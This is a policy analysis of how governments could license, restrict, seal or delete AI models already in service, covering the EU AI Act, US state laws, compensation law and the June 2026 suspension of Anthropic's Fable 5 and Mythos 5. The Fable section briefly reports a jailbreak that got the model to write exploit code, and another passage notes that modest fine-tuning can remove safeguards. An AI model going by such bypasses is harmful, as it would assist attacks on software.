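Slow cables and network taps can restrict a cluster to inference, but they don't show whether the model it runs is safe. To find out, a government can use retroactive licensing, which requires the owner of an existing model to apply for a licence. The European Union's AI Act has most of the parts that a retroactive licence would need, including a deadline for older models and a power to recall them. It isn't a licensing law, though, because a company may sell a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) without getting approval first.

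### From notice to decision

Suppose that on 1 July a country adopts a licensing law, instead of a cap, for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Heron, the imaginary model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is already on sale.

The owner of an already trained model starts by reporting that it exists, along with its training compute, its fingerprint and the sites that run it. This can be quick. A company has two weeks to tell the European Commission about a model that passes 10^25 FLOP, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models. The company may argue in the same notice that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but this doesn't delay the extra duties for such models, which apply unless the Commission accepts the argument.

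A *grace period* follows, and its length should depend on the duty. For example, under a federal framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026, developers would have six months from the start of the rules to hire an independent evaluator, but only 15 days to report a serious security incident, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Heron also needs *provisional permission* to stay in service until the regulator decides. The drafters have to choose what happens if the regulator is late, which is likely. If 50 owners applied at once and five teams of evaluators each took six weeks per model, the last owner would wait more than a year. Permission that expired on a fixed day would shut down safe models still waiting to be evaluated, but permission that lasted until the decision would in effect exempt models for as long as the regulator delayed. A sensible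 compromise is to let the permission continue only while the owner answers questions on time and does not change the weights, and to test the most capable models first.

Europe has only recently been able to compel the evaluation itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) lists the powers it gained on 2 August 2026: to demand information, evaluate a model, request safety measures or a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also warns that outside evaluators are still few and that their methods may be inconsistent at first. Two owners with similar models could therefore get different results.

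The regulator then grants the licence, grants it with conditions or refuses it. It will probably attach conditions in most cases, since refusing takes a product away from its customers, as the US government did for a few weeks in June 2026 with two Anthropic models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has a procedure that a licensing law could copy. The procedure covers AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Commission's AI Office can make them binding and close the case. The office can reopen it if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

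### Duties that an owner can meet late

Heron's owner can start safety tests, incident reports and stricter security after the law takes effect, but the new security won't recover a copy of the weights that somebody stole in May.

Training compute is fairly easy to reconstruct. A company can estimate it from the number of chips, their average speed and the time they ran, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. For Heron, a 30% error gives a range of 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the owner would know that the model exceeded the threshold even without the detailed logs.

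The owner of a model that is already trained can't seek approval before training it, show inspectors the checkpoints it deleted, or let them watch a run that has ended. These gaps matter because Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably do so during training. Regulators who license Heron late can establish how it behaves now, but they can't recover the warnings that its developer missed or ignored.

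Companies must publish a summary of the material they used for training. If the information for an older model no longer exists, or finding it would be a disproportionate burden, the European Commission lets the company leave a gap, provided the summary states and justifies it. The Commission's *General FAQ* on these summaries allows this only for companies that have made their best efforts. The Commission's guidelines add that companies need not retrain older models or make them "unlearn" material where they cannot undo past actions.

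This relief comes from the Commission's guidelines. The Act itself only requires the owners of older models to take the necessary steps. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a copyright holder could ask the Court of Justice to read the Act more strictly.

The relief also favours careless developers, because a company that kept good records has to summarise them, while one that kept none only has to publish a short statement saying so. That is tolerable for copyright, but a regulator that issues licences to prevent catastrophes should require something in return. It could require more testing of models with incomplete records, or limit who may use them.

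### The AI Act's dates for older systems

The Act has different transitional rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. A system counts as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the rules for high-risk systems but not the dates for models.

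| What already exists | On the market before | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Full compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marking of their output by 2 December 2026 |
| Systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
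| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same two dates | Full compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Systems for banned practices | No exemption | The ban applies whatever the system's age |

General-purpose models get a long grace period. A company that released a model in July 2025 has two years to comply, by which time many customers will have moved to a newer one. DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, will have been in use for more than two and a half years by its deadline. Models released after the cut-off had to comply immediately, although the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year.

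The cut-off depends on when a model reached the European market, whether by download, through paid access or as part of another product. A model that was still in training on 2 August 2025, or finished but unreleased, gets no extra time. The Commission asked the companies concerned to explain how and when they would comply, and promised "particular consideration" to those releasing their first model in the most demanding category. If a company sells a service that depends on a model it uses internally, that can also count as putting the model on the market. The rules would probably not cover a model that only the company's own researchers use, even though it may be the company's most powerful.

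Most high-risk systems get an exemption that is closer to permanent. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system in 2025 can run it for twenty years without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as nobody changes the design much. The Act's bans, however, apply to old and new systems alike, including the ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, which began on 2 December 2026.

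### How much the delays add

The old wording exempted only high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*). The Omnibus postponed that cut-off by 16 months for systems that are high-risk because of their use and by 24 months for those in regulated products. If companies launched 50 new designs a month in each group, the delays would exempt 800 more designs in the first group and 1,200 more in the second. The real launch rate is unknown but has probably been rising.

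The number of designs understates the effect because the exemption also covers copies. Under the Omnibus, a company that lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off can keep selling identical units afterwards with no new duties or certificates. For example, a company could sell its recruitment software to one customer on 1 December 2027 and to a thousand more in 2030. A rival that finished a similar product a week later would have to meet every requirement. Companies planning to launch in early 2028 therefore have a good reason to launch before the cut-off instead.

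EU lawmakers gave a fair reason for delaying the requirements. The technical standards and the national authorities were late, and companies can't easily comply with rules that haven't been fully explained. This justifies giving companies more time, but not permanently exempting everything they sell in the meantime. The lawmakers could have kept August 2026 as the cut-off and let systems launched after it comply once the standards were ready. The original Act did roughly this for regulated products, ending the exemption in August 2026, a year before the requirements began.

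The delays exempt no additional general-purpose models, because the 2025 cut-off for those models did not change. For anyone mainly worried about catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, the Omnibus therefore changed less than the long delays suggest.

### Permission to run a model but not to train it

If a regulator found Heron safe enough to use but didn't want anyone to make it stronger, a deployment-only permit would suit. The treaty drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues don't set out such a permit, so a drafter would have to write most of its terms from scratch.

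The holder could run the registered weights at the registered sites and sell access to the model. It could also change the software around the model, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, but could not train the weights further or pass them to a company without its own permit.

A complete ban on further training would be a mistake because it would stop the owner from repairing a model found to help people make weapons. The permit could allow a small amount of training for repairs if the owner files the new fingerprint and repeats the safety tests before deploying the repaired version. Scher and colleagues would allow 10^23 FLOP, which is 1/300 of the compute used to train Heron. That is ample for a repair but may also be enough to improve the model in unwanted ways, so the tests matter more than the compute limit.

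The regulator's inspectors could check compliance by comparing the fingerprint of the file in use with the one on the permit. They would also need chip controls that restrict a cluster to inference, because an owner could run the permitted file on one set of machines and train a copy on another.

A fingerprint does not show how much computing the owner uses on each question, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that models trained to reason through a problem reliably do better on many tasks when given more computing. The permit should therefore state the maximum computing per question that the evaluators tested, and exceeding it should require new tests.

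The permit should lapse on a fixed date, perhaps after two years, or earlier if the owner sells the weights or changes them without approval, or if the model fails a later test. The owner would then have to stop running the model until the regulator renewed the permit. Without an end date, the permit would closely resemble the EU's exemption for high-risk systems, under which an unchanged design can stay on the market indefinitely.

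### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its duties on "frontier developers". The National Law Review quotes the definition, which covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Because the definition uses the past tense, it includes a company whose only large model predates the law. Heron's owner would not be covered, because Heron was trained with less than a third of that compute. The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose yearly revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

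Whether SB 53 applies to an older model depends on the duty. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model released in 2025 needs no report unless it is substantially modified. The safety framework required of large developers has no such limit. The California Legislature describes it as applying to the developer's frontier models, which on a natural reading includes those already in service. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from models that the company uses only internally, which the EU's market-based cut-off largely leaves out.

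Incident reporting rules also cover older models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a duty to report critical safety incidents involving a developer's models, and does not mention when the models were released. If an old model helped someone attack a power grid, its developer would have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also regulates developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Both duties would most naturally cover every frontier model a developer operates, whatever its age. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, New York also requires system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Such a duty usually applies at release,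 so it probably has little effect on older models.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Of all these duties, the audit seems the most likely to catch a problem in an old model, because it happens every year whether or not the company releases anything. How much it catches will depend on whether auditors look at the models still in service or mainly at the newest one.

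These duties require owners of older models to disclose risks, but not to get permission to keep the models running, so they are not retroactive licensing. Disclosure may be enough for an honest company, but it would not stop a reckless one.

### Amodei's outline for Congress

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Some of these seem to cover models that have already been released. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long advocated risk assessments for "commercially released models", a phrase that would include Heron and applies equally to models released last year and next year. The limits on speed and pace concern how companies build their next models and would not affect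 finished ones.

A bill based on the outline would still have to specify whether companies must assess models they released before it passed. Amodei was clearer in a June essay, where he wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A government can only reverse a release that has already happened, but he may have meant models that get past the checks after the law takes effect, not all existing models.

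The framework that Anthropic published in June would cover older models another way, by having developers publish regular reports on their overall risk posture (every six months, according to The Decoder). A company still running Heron could hardly describe its overall risks without including Heron.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate mainly the company. Their rules would apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passed some amount, and would cover everything the company does, including how it guards its research secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff. A government would not need a cut-off date for models. Heron's owner would come under the law because of what it spends this year, and its duties would extend to Heron.

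They base their case on the weaknesses of training compute as a trigger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but its training compute almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California bill then under debate. They also list legal questions that any compute threshold leaves open. If a company restarts a failed run from a saved checkpoint, should the wasted computing count? If a regulated model invents a better design and the company uses it to train a small model, should the law cover the small one too? Regulators would have to keep revising the answers, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

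These arguments are stronger for existing models than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, because a regulator can test a finished model instead of arguing about old training records.

Rules that apply to developers can stop covering a model when it is sold. Suppose Heron's owner sells the weights to a small company that does no research and only rents out the model. The buyer's spending could be far below any sensible threshold, so the seller's most dangerous model would leave the regime on the day of the sale. SB 53 appears to have the same gap for larger models, because a buyer has not "trained" anything. With open-weight models, the gap can arise without a sale because anyone can download the weights.

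Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. This is a good answer for new models but a weaker one for old models, because the cost of training limits who can build a model but not who can run a copy. The answer will also get weaker for new models if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $19 million in three years, and a spending trigger set high enough to spare ordinary companies could miss its developer.

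They don't claim that regulating companies should replace every rule about models. For existing models, the two approaches are fairly compatible. Rules on security, incident reporting and audits can apply to the company, so no one has to argue about when a model was finished. Permission to run a dangerous model should be tied to the weights, and anyone who buys or hosts them should have to take over the licence and its conditions.

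## Withdrawing or deleting existing models

A regulator that refuses a licence for Heron still has to tell the owner what to do with the model. It could order any of four measures. They remove different amounts of danger, and compliance is much easier to check for some than for others.

| Act | What Heron's owner does | What danger remains | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending public access | Stops serving customers | The owner can still run the model, and thieves can still steal it | Send the service a request |
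| Limiting access | Serves only approved users | An approved user can misuse the model or share access | Compare the approved list with the owner's access logs |
| Sealing the weights | Encrypts the file and gives up sole control of the key | Hidden copies, or key holders who agree to break the seal | Match the sealed file to its registered fingerprint, then search for others |
| Deleting the weights | Erases every copy | Hidden copies, or training the model again | Watch the erasure of known copies, then rely on searches, staff and sworn statements |

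Anyone can check whether public access to a model has ended by trying to use it. Willison (2026) did this in June 2026 with a script that sent Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until the answers stopped. But inspectors would need the owner's logs to find out who still has private access.

To seal Heron, inspectors would first check its fingerprint against the register. The owner would then encrypt it, and a technique called secret sharing would split the key between, say, the owner and two governments, so that nobody could open the file without all three. The encrypted file could stay in the owner's building. If later tests cleared the model, the three could restore it quickly. If they decided to delete it, they could destroy their parts of the key, which would make the file useless as long as nobody had kept a copy of the key.

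Deletion also removes the risk that the key holders change their minds, but nobody can reverse it, and inspectors can't directly verify that no copy remains. Inspectors can list the machines that held the weights, look for large transfers in the logs, interview staff and reward whistleblowers. They can also watch large clusters for signs that the model is running, since a hidden copy does nothing until somebody runs it.

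After deleting Heron's weights, the owner would still have its training data, code and engineers. Without a limit on new training, it could retrain Heron in ten weeks.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

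After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

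The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak (a trick that gets past some of a model's safeguards) was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It later reported that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

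Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) finds this defence awkward because Anthropic had promoted the model as exceptionally dangerous. The two claims are compatible if, as Anthropic says, the jailbreak reached only the model's ordinary abilities. Politics may also have influenced the order. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that some people saw it as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes.

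### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

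Mayer Brown thinks the government had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere. He also treated access to a model as an export of the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power.

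Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the related argument that users get answers from the model but never see its weights. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. Yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. Giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as an export, so export law is a firmer basis for keeping weights in the country than for ending public access.

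The process was quick and closed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### What users lost and how the models came back

Customers had a few hours' notice at most. Mishcon de Reya points out that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend a service to comply with regulation, so many customers probably had no remedy. Customers also had to find every program that called the models automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised them to check internal tools, sales platforms and software agents, some of which might switch to the newest model by themselves.

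The order also interrupted safety work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Its developers in Canada could no longer do their jobs. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. If courts accepted such claims, a government that withdrew a popular model could face lawsuits from thousands of the model's customers as well as its owner.

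On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order is understandable because a government can vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

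The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

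A government can evidently get a closed model off the market in an evening. The Fable case is much weaker evidence about lasting withdrawal. Fable had been public for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and they could switch to Opus 4.8. A treaty that withdrew every model above a cap would leave customers with much worse substitutes. Anthropic also expected to get its model back, which gave it a strong reason to comply. The order didn't require the company to seal or delete anything, or even to stop its American staff from using the model. It also bound only one firm under one government, so the case doesn't show whether rival countries would believe each other's withdrawals.

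The order may still have influenced other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model broadly only after the administration gave approval in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model but calls on Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

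### Orders to delete models built on unlawful data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models. It reasons that a company shouldn't profit from data it collected illegally or from algorithms built on that data. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) traces these orders from one in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had used Facebook users' data, to one in December 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

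One example is Everalbum, whose photo-storage app Ever supplied pictures for face-recognition software. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model "developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. The company then had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand further reports and records at ten days' notice, interview willing staff and send its own people to pose as customers. The order runs for twenty years.

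Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, filed a compliance report in January 2022 and confirmed that it had deleted the models. The FTC had committed to publish the report with trade secrets removed, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. The FTC also required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to provide a sworn statement about models built with children's data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

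A sworn statement doesn't prove that no copy survived. It deters lying mainly because an executive who lies risks prison and an employee might report the lie. That may be enough for a face-recognition model that a company can rebuild with lawful data, but it is a poor safeguard for a model worth billions. Nobody can prosecute a state for perjury, so a sworn statement would be nearly useless against a government that wanted to keep a copy.

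These cases also give little legal support for deleting Heron. The FTC was responding to alleged lawbreaking, and the companies agreed to settle, whereas Heron's owner trained its model lawfully and might contest deletion in court. The commission may also have become less willing to impose such orders. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, according to Mondaq. That order had banned a review-writing service and did not involve deleting a model, but FTC officials objected to condemning a technology merely because someone might misuse it.

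The wording of the orders could still help drafters. A rule that copied "in whole or in part" might cover smaller models trained on Heron's answers, through which some of its abilities would otherwise remain available. The Cybersecurity Law Report notes that the Rite Aid order extended deletion to third parties, and an order for Heron would likewise need to cover partners with copies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) asks whether such an order destroys the owner's intellectual property rights or only one use of them. Unless the drafters answered this, Heron's owner might keep the right to its design and rebuild the model.

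### Why nobody can recall published weights

Published weights can run on private machines without a connection to the developer, so a recall would depend on users' cooperation. Suppose 100,000 people downloaded a model and 99.9% of them deleted it after a recall. The other 100 would each still have the complete model and could copy it for everyone else.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would leave published weights in use and want limits in force before anyone trains a dangerous model. They doubt that government monitoring of private consumer computers would work and consider it morally undesirable even if it did.

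The export controls used in June would probably fail against open-weight models too. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and argues that even Anthropic had a plausible claim to that exemption. Withdrawing a closed model also achieves little if anyone can download another that does the same thing. One of the models that matched Fable's exploit code in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models.

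Governments can still restrict hosting by ordering download sites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop offering the model, which would make the model harder for new users to get. American publishers might object on free-speech grounds. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for releases if it has proper procedural safeguards.

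Regulators can also restrict *large-scale use*, because inspectors can find the data centres it needs. *Further training* is harder to restrict. A monitored large cluster could not easily exceed the 10^23 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but 16 unmonitored H100s can perform about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP in a day, which is more than enough to remove a model's safeguards. These limits would therefore reduce ordinary commercial use much more than misuse by a few skilled people.

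### Whether an owner could demand a hearing or payment

The American owner of a closed model could complain that the government gave it no fair hearing. Mark and Scher expect the commercial value of a model to count as a private interest under the Constitution's due process clauses. A court would weigh that interest against the government's, and consider the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be liable. An AI company could ask for similar treatment. Mark and Scher recommend licences that lapse unless the owner renews them, because an owner has a much weaker claim to a licence after it expires.

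The owner could also demand compensation. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Secret weights are probably property, since the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It is less clear whether a ban on using them counts as taking them. Courts usually consider the owner's economic loss, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

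Owners of dangerous goods often lose such cases. In 2018 the government told owners of bump stocks, which make a rifle fire faster, to destroy or surrender them, and a federal appeals court denied compensation in 2021. But the court reasoned that an older law against machine guns had always limited the owners' rights. Heron's owner faced no comparable law when it trained the model.

Whether the government owes compensation could depend on how a model is withdrawn. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required compensation when the government took part of raisin growers' crops. Moving Heron's weights to a government vault looks closer to that than ordering the owner to stop serving customers. If the owner kept the encrypted file and shared only the key, the government would have a better defence.

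The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires fair compensation when a government takes property in the public interest. An owner could invoke *legitimate expectations* under EU law too, but would need precise and unconditional assurances from an authority entitled to give them. EU courts also reject the argument if a prudent business could have foreseen the change. Since the Commission can now order recalls under the AI Act, a company releasing a model in Europe today would struggle to argue that a recall was unforeseeable.

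Investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a state before an arbitration tribunal. They generally wouldn't help Heron's owner against its own government, but a foreign shareholder might have a claim. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought one after Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants early, and in 2021 Germany settled by agreeing to pay Vattenfall and three other companies about €2.4 billion. Uruguay, however, won a case that Philip Morris brought over its tobacco-packaging rules. The tribunal accepted in 2016 that the rules were a genuine public health measure. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could avoid much of the risk of such claims by agreeing to bar them for withdrawals the treaty requires.

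### Paying firms that knew limits were coming

The case against compensation is strongest for a company that trained a model after a government had announced a ban. The company could have avoided the loss, and a guarantee of payment would have encouraged it to spend more on a model it might soon have to give up, with taxpayers covering the loss. Many people would also resent paying a company to stop doing something dangerous.

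But companies have had mixed signals about what to expect. The US order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to submit reports but not to get permission. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, yet ten days later the government withdrew two new models. A company that relied on the 2026 order misjudged the risk, but it was not obviously careless.

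Compensation would also discourage governments from withdrawing models on weak evidence. The June order cost Anthropic and its customers money but the Commerce Department very little. And paying owners to surrender models would give them less reason to hide copies, which matters a great deal when inspectors can't verify deletion.

Courts have sometimes judged notice by the date of each investment. In *Monsanto*, the company had given pesticide data to regulators over many years, but the Supreme Court protected the company's expectation of secrecy only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. Germany's constitutional court ruled similarly in 2016 that the nuclear companies deserved compensation for certain investments made between late 2010 and March 2011, just after the government had extended the plants' lives.

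An AI law could follow this approach by repaying only training costs from before the ban's announcement. It would also have to choose between repaying costs and paying market value. At $2 per chip-hour, training Heron for ten weeks on 10,000 H100s cost about $34 million. If the model would have earned $500 million a year for two more years, its owner could demand close to $1 billion. Repaying costs seems fairer, since paying market value would imply that the owner was entitled to keep selling a model the regulator had found unsafe. But American courts might not accept this, because they normally base compensation for taken property on market value.

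### Promises to keep retired models

Deleting existing models would conflict with some developers' promises to preserve them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included some users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in April 2025 that his company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for historians.

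A company's promise to preserve a model can't override a law, but a regulator could often let the company keep its promise by sealing the weights instead of having them deleted. Anthropic, for example, promised to preserve its models, but not to keep them in service. Investigators may also want the weights, because a model that has caused harm is evidence of how the harm happened. The Everalbum order let the company keep material that it needed as evidence or that another law required it to retain. The company had to describe what it kept and, within 30 days after the obligation to keep it ended, confirm under oath that it had deleted the material.

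Sealing is therefore usually the better choice for a closed model, especially while its safety is in dispute. Deletion makes more sense for a model so dangerous that the risk of someone breaking the seal outweighs anything researchers could learn from it.

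## Changes to a model that end its exemption

A regulator that lets Heron stay in service must also decide how much the owner may change it before it counts as a new model. Developers usually keep training a model after release to correct mistakes, add skills or make it refuse dangerous requests, and some release a new version every week. If the law set no limit, Heron's owner could keep training it into the forbidden successor under Heron's exemption, but a ban on all changes would prevent repairs.

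### Five possible tests

| Test | The exemption ends when | A change it catches | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added | Further training passes a set amount | One long training run | A short run on excellent data |
| Compute accumulated | All training since the beginning passes a cap | Many small runs | A short run on excellent data |
| Capability | The model does much better on chosen tests | A short run that teaches hacking | A skill that nobody tested |
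| Intended purpose | The owner puts the system to a new use | A chatbot that starts ranking job applicants | A system that gets better at its old job |
| Design | The owner rebuilds an important part | A newer model inside an old product | The same product in a riskier setting |

Regulators can check the two compute tests against chip logs, but compute only loosely indicates how much further training improves a model. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after pre-training can match the gains from 5 to 20 times more training compute. They would still leave post-training out of the compute total, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recalculate the total each time. Instead, they would repeat the capability tests periodically and whenever a version amounts to a new model family. This is reasonable for a law that screens new models,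 but it would leave all of an exempt model's further training uncounted between tests.

A capability test has to compare each version of a model with the one on the register. Suppose a hacking test can only detect gains of two points or more, and each weekly update adds half a point. Comparing each version with the previous week's would never show a gain, even though the model would gain 26 points in a year.

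### The AI Act's tests for high-risk systems

Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the intended purpose for which it was assessed. A system changed in this way counts as new and needs another assessment, and whoever made the change takes on the provider's duties.

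*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, gives some examples. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised on the series it belongs to. In one example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then also uses the system to decide on promotions, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification.

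According to the paper, smaller changes are much harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one. The classification depends largely on whether the first assessment covered such changes, so a vendor has a reason to describe its future plans as broadly as the authorities will accept. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act explicitly says that changes don't count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

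According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on sale before the rules began only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the relevant date. The Act's articles don't define this phrase, but its preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

That equivalence is hard to apply to old systems, because the definition compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, and a system sold before the rules began never needed one. There is no list of the changes its provider planned, so a strict authority could treat every change as unforeseen. A lenient authority could decide that a change can't affect compliance with requirements that never applied to the system. CERRE sees a similar problem with general-purpose AI systems, which also lack an assessed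 version to compare changes with.

Authorities would probably fall back on the EU's general handbook for product rules, known as the Blue Guide. Under the guide, an altered product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not cover, and if the hazard is different or the risk is higher. Software updates can count as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance. This test is useful for ordinary bug fixes but not very useful for retraining, which can make a system more accurate for one group of people and less accurate for another.

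Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that identical units of an old system share its exemption, so one update can also end many exemptions at once. If a vendor sent a significant redesign to a thousand customers, all thousand systems would presumably lose the exemption.

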